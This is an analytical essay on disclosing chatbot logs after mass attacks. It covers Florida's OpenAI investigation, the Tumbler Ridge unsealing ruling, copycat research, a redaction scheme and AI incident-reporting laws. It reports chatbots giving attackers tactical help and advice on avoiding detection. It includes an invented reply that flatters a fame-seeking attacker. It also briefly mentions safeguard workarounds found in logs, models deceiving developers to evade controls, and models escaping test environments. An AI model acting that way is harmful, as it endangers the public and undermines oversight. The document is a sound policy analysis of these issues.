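On 9 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a civil investigation of OpenAI. ClickOrlando's *Watch police open fire on accused FSU shooter* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company and its chatbot had "facilitated" the shooting. The office of Jack Campbell, the state attorney prosecuting the murder case, had released the logs, but Campbell did not interpret them for the public. "I won't be commenting on the evidence at all until we're in the courtroom," he told WPTV.

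Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation on 21 April. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. He accused the chatbot of giving the gunman specific advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). But he also said the state was in "uncharted territory" and did not yet know whether OpenAI was criminally liable.

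The subpoenas sought OpenAI's policies on threats to others, self-harm and reporting crime, and the dates of any changes between 1 March 2024 and 17 April 2026. Prosecutors also asked for organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT employees on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Those lists could help them find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", as Uthmeier put it to reporters. The published list of demands does not include the enforcement record for the suspect's account or the model record.

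OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters said that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime," as Michigan Public reported, and defended the chatbot's answers as factual. OpenAI would not tell the Florida Phoenix when it had first contacted the police.

The dispute has grown since then. A victim's widow sued OpenAI in May, after state authorities had described the chatbot's replies (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026). On 1 June, Florida brought a civil suit against the company and Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In September, Attorney General James Uthmeier called for new penalties for companies whose chatbots abet crimes (Rohrer, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting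 crimes in Florida*, 2026). Later that month, he asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it added safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). Criminal charges against the company still appeared to be only a possibility at the end of September (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026).

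The murder trial has moved slowly too. The court scheduled it for November 2025, then March 2026, then October. At a hearing in May 2026, the defence lawyer, Blake Johnson, said the chatbot conversations and the attorney general's investigation of OpenAI had complicated his work. Judge Lance Neff disagreed, saying a defendant is entitled to "a fair trial, not a perfect trial", according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026). He also said Florida's constitution gives victims a right to see the case resolved, as ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time* (2026) reported. The trial has nonetheless been delayed again, to June 2027, according to Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026).

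### Did his remarks serve the public?

Uthmeier had good reasons to speak publicly. Hundreds of millions of people were using the product, and if it had a dangerous fault, they needed to know before a murder trial ended. The logs were already in the news, so he revealed little that a determined reader could not find. The announcement also put pressure on OpenAI to explain itself and let voters see how he was using the state's power.

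But he described only the most incriminating part of the log. In other conversations the chatbot had suggested that the user see a counsellor or call a crisis line, though WCTV found no sign that it had confronted the user about his suicidal thoughts or his questions about guns and the campus. People need both facts to judge the chatbot, and neither appears in the remarks that reporters quoted. OpenAI's reply was also selective. It said that the answers were factual, which does not explain why the chatbot kept giving them to someone who had been talking about suicide.

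Uthmeier also treated the defendant's guilt as settled. He said the chatbot had advised "the shooter before he committed such heinous crimes", according to ClickOrlando's *Florida's probe into OpenAI and the FSU shooting* (2026). His legal theory almost requires him to assume guilt, since OpenAI cannot have abetted a murder unless someone committed one. Florida bars lawyers from making public statements that they should know are substantially likely to prejudice a trial. Uthmeier was running for election in November, as Schneider noted, which gave him a reason to want attention.

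The murder comparison could help the defence. If jurors have to choose between execution and life in prison, a defence lawyer could argue that the chatbot shares the blame and quote the state's chief legal officer in support.

The announcement seems justified, but the description of the log does not. Uthmeier was demanding OpenAI's policies and staff lists, and he could have explained why without saying what the defendant had asked. The damage to the trial is probably modest, since Neff said that video allegedly shows two of the acts charged, and jurors will presumably see many of the messages in court anyway. Releasing the log wholesale is the greater danger, because most of it may never be in evidence. But the release also let reporters check both Uthmeier's account and OpenAI's, so keeping everything secret would have had a drawback too.

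### "Under investigation" as a reason for silence

A provider that withholds information only because a case is "under investigation" has not identified any harm that disclosure would cause, and a case can stay open for years. The Florida trial is due to begin about 26 months after the shooting, and appeals in a death penalty case can last for decades.

Most of the facts a provider should publish first can do little harm to a case. If OpenAI had told the Florida Phoenix the date it contacted the police, that would not have warned an accomplice or changed what a witness remembered. Jurors would also have learned nothing from the date about whether the defendant was guilty. Accident investigators often release basic facts while a police investigation of the same event is still open.

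A public statement needs some changes when the defendant is alive. The company should write "the man charged with the shooting", since a jury has not yet decided whether he did it. If it banned him for violent messages, it can disclose the ban but withhold the reason until the trial, because jurors might take the reason as proof that he is a dangerous person. It should not release or describe the conversations, even to rebut an official who has done so.

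A provider may also stay silent to protect itself. OpenAI is a target of the Florida investigation, and prosecutors could use a careless statement against it. Caution is reasonable, but the company should say that it is staying silent on its lawyers' advice, so that people don't think the police asked it to.

### A written request with an end date

Police who want a provider to withhold facts should ask in writing, with the signature of a senior officer or prosecutor. They should identify the facts and the harm that disclosing them would cause. The request should expire within 30 days unless police renew it. The company should keep the request itself secret only if disclosing it would alert a suspect.

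In the invented Port Ellery case, the police might write on 5 May:

> Please do not disclose before 4 June that the attacker's messages mention a man who lent him a van. We have not found this man, and he may destroy evidence if he learns that we are looking for him. We do not object to your publishing the dates of the account, the automated flag, your staff's reviews or your contacts with us.

The last sentence prevents the company from using a narrow police request as an excuse to hide its own embarrassing decisions.

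American securities law has used a similar system since December 2023. A listed company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The US Attorney General can delay the disclosure by finding in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Under the Department of Justice (2023) guidelines, the first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more if the risk continues. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final delay of up to 60 days, but only for national security. To delay beyond those 120 days, the company needs a special order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

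The guidelines contain two ideas worth copying. Officials must ask whether disclosing a cyberattack would be dangerous, not whether the attack itself was. They can also delay only part of a disclosure, for example by letting a company say when an attack happened but not how. The same approach would let a chatbot provider publish the date of a ban while withholding an accomplice's name.

A delay also ends unless officials extend it. A company that wants more time should ask at least five business days before its current period expires. If the period expires without an answer, the company must file within four business days, according to Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023).

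Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the Attorney General has allowed a delay. A Justice Department official said in June 2024 that it had happened "on a number of occasions" (Ervine, 2024, *Cybersecurity*). At least two companies have since disclosed delays. AT&T announced in July 2024 that thieves had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, 84 days after it learned of the theft. The department had approved delays in May and June. F5, a network technology company, disclosed a breach in October 2025 after the department approved a delay in September. These examples cannot show whether the department grants delays too readily.

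Business groups object to the underlying duty to disclose because they say it makes companies publish too early and exposes them to lawsuits over incomplete statements, LexBlog reported. The objection is somewhat valid for chatbot providers too, but much less so if they publish only checkable facts at first.

The precedent fits chatbot cases imperfectly. The securities rule sets a deadline, so officials have to act if they want a delay. A chatbot provider generally has no legal duty to tell the public anything, so it would have to commit in advance to publishing when a police request for delay expires. A small police force may also miss a renewal date while investigating a mass killing. The provider should send the police a reminder a week beforehand and call them before it publishes.

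The risk that disclosure will prejudice jurors needs a different procedure. If police had asked OpenAI to delay disclosure at the end of April 2025, a 120-day limit would have expired that August, nearly two years before the trial. Renewing the request every month until the verdict would turn a temporary delay into routine secrecy. Prosecutors or defence lawyers who think disclosure could prejudice the jury should instead ask the trial judge to decide which conversations must be released later. The Constitution may make it hard for a judge to restrict what a company discloses when it is not a party to the case, so the provider should agree beforehand to respect the decision.

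## Releasing the conversations themselves

On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in the Northern District of California, ruled in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits that the attacker's ChatGPT logs should be released, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI and Sam Altman had opposed the release, which she set for 8 December. As of 5 December, OpenAI could still ask an appeals court to step in.

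Corley had authority over the logs because they were in the court's files. Material exchanged in discovery usually stays private, but once a party files it with the court, the public can generally read it unless a judge agrees to seal it. A reporter could not use her order to demand a killer's conversations from a provider that nobody has sued.

### The test for keeping court records secret

In *Snitko v. U.S.* (2022), a judge in the Central District of California began with a "strong presumption in favor of access to court records". Anyone who wants to keep a document secret has to overcome that presumption, and how much they must show depends on why the document is before the court. The leading case is *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group, LLC*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. If the document accompanies a motion that is more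 than tangentially related to the merits of the lawsuit, the party needs "compelling reasons" to keep it secret. If the motion concerns a side issue, such as a routine discovery dispute, the party needs only "good cause", an easier standard to meet.

Compelling reasons for sealing court records must be specific, supported by facts, and strong enough to outweigh both the history of public access to those records and the policies that favour disclosure. Courts accept, for example, trade secrets and the risk that someone will use the files to spread libel. Even then, the judge may seal only the passages that need it, as the Southern District of California explained in *Hastings v. Ford Motor Company* (2022).

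General warnings of danger are not enough to justify withholding records. KMTG, a California law firm, describes a case in which a city argued that releasing records would hinder its operations or endanger people. The Ninth Circuit found this argument too vague and also rejected the FBI's "broad, categorical approach."

### Why OpenAI's arguments failed

OpenAI asked Corley to seal all the logs. According to The Canadian Press, she called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" when the media had already reported many of the conversations, and found that the company had not met its burden.

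OpenAI relied partly on the RCMP's investigation, but Corley pointed out that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything. The police had also had plenty of time to collect what they needed. In September their spokesman, Kris Clark, told The Canadian Press that every company had complied with the requests they sent. Perhaps publication could still harm the investigation in a way outsiders cannot see, but if so, OpenAI could have asked the RCMP for a letter identifying the harm.

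Corley also rejected the company's argument from British Columbia's privacy law, calling it a "vague reference" and noting that the provincial government opposed sealing. OpenAI's reliance on that law was also awkward because the company was still contesting the order from the province's privacy commissioner, as The Canadian Press had reported in October.

Corley added that the motions had been pending for more than a month and that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because a former classmate cannot object to a passage about themselves in a sealed document they have never seen. Federal Rule 5.2 requires anyone filing a document to reduce children's names to initials, but even initials may identify a child in a town of about 2,400 people. The rule does not protect adults whom the attacker named.

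OpenAI's remaining argument, that the Stored Communications Act protected the logs, failed because the company did not show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The plaintiffs asked for much narrower redactions, and Corley granted most of their known requests. She let them withhold "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing those passages under seal. She refused to redact what the plaintiffs called "potential minor sexual content". The attacker had told ChatGPT she was a minor with mental health problems, and Corley considered it a central issue in the lawsuits how the chatbot responded to such a user, including its alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

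She was right that the public needs to know how the chatbot responded, but it may not need to read every word of the fantasies. A label describing the type of request, followed by the chatbot's reply with the explicit parts removed, would have shown most of what matters.

Medical details present a similar problem. In *Civil Beat Law Center v. Maile* (2024), the Ninth Circuit struck down Hawaii court rules that automatically sealed all medical and health records. A provider that wants to protect what a user wrote about an illness will therefore have to argue for sealing each passage separately.

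### Does the Stored Communications Act cover ChatGPT?

Corley found that OpenAI had failed to prove its point, so another company could still prove it with better evidence. Other judges also do not have to follow her. The answer depends on definitions that Congress wrote in 1986, when email was new.

The Act protects messages held by an "electronic communication service", which gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". Read literally, that definition includes ChatGPT, since people send it text over the internet and receive text back. But in *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that merely receiving messages from customers did not make Amazon such a service. If a ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI's own product, OpenAI looks more like Amazon than like an email company, which carries messages to somebody else.

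The Act also protects data held by a "remote computing service", which offers the public "computer storage or processing services". This definition suits a chatbot better, though Congress was thinking of firms that stored files or ran payrolls for businesses without large computers of their own. It even covers text that a computer creates by processing what the customer sent, which is a fair description of a chatbot's reply.

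However, the protection covers only data that the company holds solely to provide storage or processing, and it does not apply if the company is allowed to read the contents for other purposes. OpenAI trains its models on many users' conversations unless they opt out, and its staff review some conversations for safety. A judge might therefore find that the Act covers a business account whose conversations OpenAI promises not to use, but not an ordinary personal account. It would be odd, though, for a company to lose the Act's protection because it checked for users planning violence.

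Even a clear ruling that the Act applies might not have kept these logs sealed. The Act limits what a provider may disclose, but Corley was unsealing the court's own files. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, so if OpenAI is the recipient, it can give that consent itself.

The law is less clear when a provider wants to publish a log without a lawsuit. Until an appeals court settles the question, the provider should first get a court order or the consent of the user's legal representative.

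### What Mother Jones had already published

By the time Corley ruled, parts of the logs had been public for ten weeks. On 24 September 2026, Mark Follman, the national affairs editor of *Mother Jones*, published the first report on the contents of the attacker's two ChatGPT accounts. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the history and spoken to several people who knew about it. Until then, the public had known only about the ban, the reason for it and the existence of a second account.

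Follman reported that the conversations included long violent fantasies, discussions of weapons, talk of becoming notorious, and uploaded images of violence and self-harm. The chatbot sometimes refused to engage, but at other times it gave the attacker what she asked for and advised her on how to avoid detection. She was still using it on the day of the attack. A second article, in November, drew on several unnamed sources.

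These reports weakened the case for secrecy because sealing a document cannot restore the privacy of a passage that millions of people have already read about. But this argument applies only to the passages that leaked. If judges released a whole log because part of it had leaked, they would reward the leaker, and people involved in a lawsuit often have a motive to leak. The better approach is for judges to check whether each passage is already public.

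The leak also did more harm in one respect than Corley's order would. The article quoted replies with tactical detail, and other news organisations repeated them. Readers still could not see most of the surrounding conversation, so they could not judge, for instance, how often the chatbot refused. A careful release would remove the tactical lines and show the rest.

The logs probably will not show whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account; that information is in the enforcement record. Follman asked OpenAI whether they had, and the company declined to answer any of his questions.

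### The evidence on imitation

Some attackers study earlier attackers, and a published log would give them new material. Researchers disagree about how often news of one mass killing leads to another.

Sherry Towers and colleagues (2015) took dated lists of American mass killings and school shootings and fitted them to a model first used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, killings happen at a background rate, and each one temporarily raises the chance of more:

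rate today = background rate + the sum, over past killings, of (*n* / *T*) × e^(−days since that killing / *T*)

Here *n* is the average number of further killings that each one prompts, and *T* is the average number of days the effect lasts. For mass killings with firearms, the researchers estimated *n* as at least 0.30 and *T* as 13 days. Such killings happened about once every two weeks, or 0.07 a day. One killing would therefore raise the daily rate by about 0.02 at first, an increase of nearly a third, and the effect would then fade. For school shootings, *n* was at least 0.22.

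The researchers suspected news coverage because they found no such clustering in shootings that killed fewer people, which usually get only local attention. They did not measure coverage, and killings can also cluster for other reasons, such as the school calendar.

Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson (2017) looked at 323 mass killings in the United States between 2006 and 2016 and found that the gaps between them were consistent with random events occurring at a steady rate. A test like this could miss a weak effect, but the finding makes the earlier result look less secure.

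Michael Jetter and Jay Walker (2018) tried to isolate the effect of coverage. They counted shooting stories on the television programme *ABC World News Tonight* from 2013 to mid-2016. Because shootings also cause coverage, they needed something that changed coverage without affecting shooters. They used deaths in natural disasters around the world, which push other stories off the news. They found that more coverage led to more shootings over the next four to ten days, and estimated that it explained 55% of the mass shootings in their sample. That seems far too high, because they counted any incident with at least four people shot, including many gang fights and family killings that news coverage probably did little to cause.

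James Alan Fox and colleagues (2021) found the opposite when they studied public mass shootings from 2000 to 2018. They modelled shootings and coverage together, so that each could influence the other. Shootings strongly increased coverage, but coverage did not increase shootings in the short term.

None of this research tested the effect of releasing an attacker's own words. A news story is short, reaches millions of people and usually includes the killer's name and face, while a chat log may run to thousands of pages and hardly anyone will finish it. Its few readers may include the people most likely to copy the attack, though researchers and threat assessors will read it too.

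The evidence on that narrower danger is better, although it comes from individual cases. In 2015 Follman and Becca Andrews counted at least 74 plots and attacks inspired by the 1999 Columbine school massacre, 21 of them carried out. They could not know how many of those people would have turned violent anyway. In 2024 a Nashville judge found that the attacker at the city's Covenant School had used earlier killers' writings as a guide, copying some of their methods and choices of target.

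In 2006, the sheriff responsible for the Columbine case released nearly a thousand pages of documents, including the killers' journals, but withheld videos they had made of themselves, partly for fear of copycats. His office later destroyed the videos. A provider that withholds conversations should preserve them, because sealed records can still be useful to investigators.

Research on suicide reporting gives some guidance on what to leave out. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of reporting on celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by 13% afterwards. When the reports mentioned the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Mass murder is far rarer, and coverage of it may have different effects, but these findings are still a good reason to remove details of method first.

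On this evidence, the fear of imitation justifies withholding methods and passages that present the attacker as a hero or a celebrity, but not the whole log. The chatbot's ordinary replies are much less likely to inspire anyone.

### Ways around the safeguards

A log may also show how to get dangerous help from a chatbot. Even someone with no interest in the attacker could use the method, which may still work on the current version of the product.

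The provider should test these passages on its current models and fix any weakness it finds. But "we are still fixing it" could become a permanent excuse for not publishing, so the delay needs a limit. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A provider could accept the same limit for disclosing that its safeguards failed and what it changed. The exact wording of the passages should stay sealed if it might still get past the safeguards on other companies' chatbots.

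### Ordinary users and the 20 million logs

Users who ask for mental health or legal advice, two common uses that Bloomberg Law noted, have the most reason to hold back if chats become public. Two ChatGPT users have already brought a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

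Fear of being watched can change what people do online. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped by a fifth or more after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American government surveillance. But that surveillance could affect anyone. Releasing one dead attacker's conversations should frighten people much less, because most do not expect to commit a mass killing. It might still discourage someone with violent thoughts from describing them to a chatbot, a conversation that could be either helpful or dangerous.

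The newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI affects many more ordinary users. The newspapers wanted the 20 million conversations to search for copies of their articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Wang first ordered OpenAI to hand over the conversations, without identifying details, in November 2025. By December, OpenAI was also under orders to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action, according to a court memorandum by OpenAI (2025).

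Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications", the National Law Review reported. The users did submit them voluntarily, but most surely did not expect a newspaper's lawyers to read them. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Her order, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), calls for a protocol to remove identifying details from these logs too.

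Removing names does not always keep people anonymous. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million internet searches by some 650,000 customers, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified a 62-year-old woman in Georgia from her searches. The protective order makes the ChatGPT logs safer than AOL's, and Wang relied on such "multiple layers of protection", according to PYMNTS.

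OpenAI had a stronger privacy argument about the 20 million logs than about the Tumbler Ridge logs, because the users in the larger set had done nothing to attract attention. OpenAI still lost, because lawyers would read the logs in confidence. A public release has no such safeguard, so whoever prepares one has to remove private details first.

### The Covenant School notebooks

In Tumbler Ridge, the victims' families who sued wanted the conversations released, but after another school shooting, victims' families fought to keep the attacker's writings secret.

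On 27 March 2023 a former pupil killed three children and three adults at the Covenant School, a private Christian school in Nashville, before police shot the attacker dead. Police found the attacker's notebooks, and news organisations, a gun-rights group and others sued the city under Tennessee's public records law to obtain them. The plaintiffs argued that the public needed to understand the motive and judge the police's work. Judge I'Ashea Myles let the school, the church that shares its site and parents of pupils join the case. The parents said that publication would hurt their children again and might inspire other killers.

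The attacker's parents then gave their rights in the writings to the families, who claimed copyright. In July 2024 Myles ruled against release, relying on that copyright and on exceptions for open investigations and school security. The losing side appealed. A conservative commentator had already published photographs of three pages in November 2023, and a news site published dozens more in September 2024.

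In April 2025 the Nashville police closed the case with a report that described the attacker's writings at length and concluded that the main motive was notoriety. This was a useful compromise because it answered the main public question without reproducing the notebooks, but it required people to trust the police's summary. The police had not written the notebooks and had little to fear from them, so their summary deserved more trust than a chatbot provider's summary of its own product's replies would.

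| | Tumbler Ridge logs | Covenant School notebooks | 20 million ChatGPT logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose words | A dead attacker's and a chatbot's | A dead attacker's | Ordinary users' and a chatbot's |
| Who would read them | Anyone | Anyone | Lawyers and experts, in confidence |
| Who objected | OpenAI | Pupils' parents, the school and the church | OpenAI |
| Decision | Release with narrow redactions | No release | Hand over without identifying details |
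| Main ground | OpenAI's reasons were too general | Copyright and state exceptions | Relevance, with enough protection for privacy |

The copyright argument would be weaker for a chat log. Under OpenAI's terms, users keep the rights to what they type, so an attacker's heirs could transfer those rights to the victims' families. But American copyright law generally does not protect text that no human wrote, such as the chatbot's replies, which are the part of the log the public has most reason to see.

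The Covenant families matter more as a warning against assuming that all victims' families want the same thing. Many people hurt in the Tumbler Ridge attack may not have sued, and Corley heard no objection from them. She left five days between her order and the release. A relative who learned of the release from the news on 5 December had three days to prepare. The provider and the lawyers should offer every victim's family notice of the release date, a description of what the log contains and someone to call.

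### A redaction procedure

The neutral person who reads the log on the families' behalf could also prepare the public version, since the provider and the families' lawyers both have a stake in what it shows.

The reader should go through the log four times, looking for one kind of content each time.

| Content | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's words | Whatever readers need to understand the replies and the attacker's state of mind | Boasts, manifestos, sexual detail, and private facts with no bearing on the attack; all uploaded images |
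| Chatbot's replies | Everything by default, including refusals, praise and advice to seek help | Only passages that fall under the two rows below, or that repeat something withheld above |
| Tactical content | The subject in general terms, and whether the chatbot refused, helped partly or helped fully | Methods, targets, timing, equipment, and ways around safeguards, whoever wrote them |
| Third parties | Their role, if it matters, under a label such as "Relative A" | Names, health, sexuality, accusations, and details that would identify them |

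Every gap in a released conversation should be labeled with the number of words removed. Lawyers for the provider and the families can then challenge a label, and a judge can compare it with the full text. The complete log should stay under seal for courts and investigators.

The labels must be neutral so that readers can judge what the chatbot could have known when it answered. If a question looked innocent but turned out to be part of a plan, labeling it "planning question" would make the chatbot's answer look worse than it was.

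One person will not catch every mention of other people in a log. If there are 400 mentions and a careful reader misses 2% of them, eight would get through on average. A second reader who independently missed 2% would reduce that average to 0.16, with about a 15% chance of at least one slip. In practice both readers may miss the same nickname, so someone who knows the town should also check. The provider can also contact the people named and show them what the public version will say about them.

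The final step is to make a new file without the withheld text. In 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, drew black boxes over parts of a court filing, and reporters read the hidden words by copying and pasting them.

Suppose that the log in the invented Port Ellery case includes this passage:

> At 9:14 p.m. on 14 March the man wrote, "Nobody at the depot has talked to me since Dennis Orr took my shift. Everyone knows he was in hospital with his nerves." The chatbot answered, "That sounds lonely. Is there someone outside work you could talk to?" At 9:20 he asked, "Which sailing has the most people on it?" The chatbot replied, "The 5:40 on Fridays. Shall I find you a quieter one?" At 9:31 he wrote, "One day they'll put my name on that terminal." The chatbot answered, "What a great goal! What would you like people to remember you for?"

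The public version might read:

> At 9:14 p.m. on 14 March the man wrote, "Nobody at the depot has talked to me since [dispute with Colleague A, 5 words]. [Health of Colleague A, 9 words.]" The chatbot answered, "That sounds lonely. Is there someone outside work you could talk to?" At 9:20 he asked [a question about ferry services, 8 words]. The chatbot [answered fully and offered more help, 11 words]. At 9:31 he wrote [that he expected to become well known, 9 words]. The chatbot answered, "What a great goal! What would you like people to remember you for?"

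Replacing only Orr's name would not have been enough, because everyone at the depot knows who took the shift. After an attack on the terminal, the question about sailings shows how the man chose when to attack, even though the question may be harmless in itself and any passenger could find the answer. The line about the man's name is removed because other people looking for fame might admire it.

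The chatbot's last reply stays in full, although the company would probably like to remove it. On its own, the reply looks like encouragement. After reading the earlier messages, some readers will decide that the chatbot misunderstood a lonely man's ambition, and others that it should have asked what he meant.

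## Reporting to regulators and incident databases

A redacted chat log lets people judge one attack. Someone has to collect comparable facts from every provider to find out whether the same fault contributed to several attacks. Regulators can demand those facts by law, while incident databases mostly gather what is already public.

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make AI companies report serious incidents, and Canada's parliament is considering a bill with a looser reporting duty. If an attacker killed eight people after taking a chatbot's advice, only the EU's rules would be likely to require a prompt report, and a provider could dispute even that requirement.

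| Law, and its status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Mainly harm to more than 50 people from listed kinds of model behaviour | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised totals once a year, from January 2027 |
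| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Almost the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force for newer models | A death, or other serious harm, to which a powerful general-purpose model led directly or indirectly | "Without undue delay"; ten days for a death under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
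| EU AI Act, Article 73, largely postponed | The same kinds of harm from a "high-risk" system | Ten days for a death, 15 for most other harm | The authority of the country where the harm occurred | Nothing automatically |
| Canada's Bill C-34, before a committee | No particular event; providers file a regular safety plan | For future regulations to set | A new Digital Safety Commission | The plan, without the circumstances of any notification to police |

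### Eight deaths under the American laws

SB 53 applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
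- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- the company loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives the company to get around its controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A shooting planned with a chatbot could count only as a catastrophic risk that came true. It would qualify only if the model contributed to a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall short, with 35 people killed or injured, even if every injury was serious. The 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, the deadliest at an American school or university, would also fall short, with 32 people killed and 17 shot and wounded.

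Even with a high enough death toll, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder if a person did it. A prosecutor might invoke the murder clause, since Florida's attorney general has said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. But a chatbot that answers a user's questions is hardly acting on its own in the sense the clause seems to intend. The law also disregards information available elsewhere in much the same form, which is how OpenAI described ChatGPT's replies in the Las Vegas and Florida cases.

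Whether California's law requires a company to report an attack could also depend on the model involved. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs blame GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train that model, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that it was well below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California encourages companies to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it.

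Legislators had a good reason to set the threshold so high. They wanted early warning of disasters, and if companies had to report every crime by a chatbot user, the emergency office could miss the few reports that mattered. But the law does not entitle California, where OpenAI is based, to a report on any of the three attacks described at the start.

A bereaved family could file a report instead. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where companies and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. But Cal OES is required to review only the companies' reports, and the same definition of a critical safety incident applies to everyone. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, according to the section's text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business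 and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027. The summary will contain only anonymised and combined information, so readers may be unable to identify individual incidents.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with an even higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law borrows most of California's definitions. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, but they still don't have to report an attack that the definitions exclude. Illinois has since passed its own incident-reporting law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

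California may widen its law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations on expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Two months later, the agencies recommended it, along with emergency power to shut down dangerous models. However, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justifies the changes by citing models that escaped from test environments, not users who attacked people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) also urges California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Congress could intervene first, as a draft federal bill from June would override such laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft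 proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

### The EU's test of cause

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other kinds of damage, so a single death can be enough to require a report.

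The Commission set out the details in a code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. A company that learns its model was involved in a death has ten days to send a first report. It must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report should set out the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, any failure of the safeguards and any related near misses. No other text in the table requires so much of what an investigator would want to know.

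If the Tumbler Ridge attack had happened in Lyon on the same date, and OpenAI had found the attacker's account the next day, its first report would have been due by 21 February. That was a day after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the company had banned her.

OpenAI could have argued that no report was due, because the fact that the user had an account does not mean that the chatbot led to the deaths. The code also covers cases in which a company suspects a causal link with reasonable likelihood, and the word "indirectly" seems broad enough to include advice that a user later acted on. But the provider is the first to judge whether there is such a link to its own product. If it expects lawsuits, it has a strong incentive not to suspect one, since a plaintiff's lawyer may treat the report as an admission of fault.

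OpenAI would also have had more time to comply with the act, which gives companies until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4o. In February 2026, OpenAI's commitment under the code might therefore have been stronger than its legal duty.

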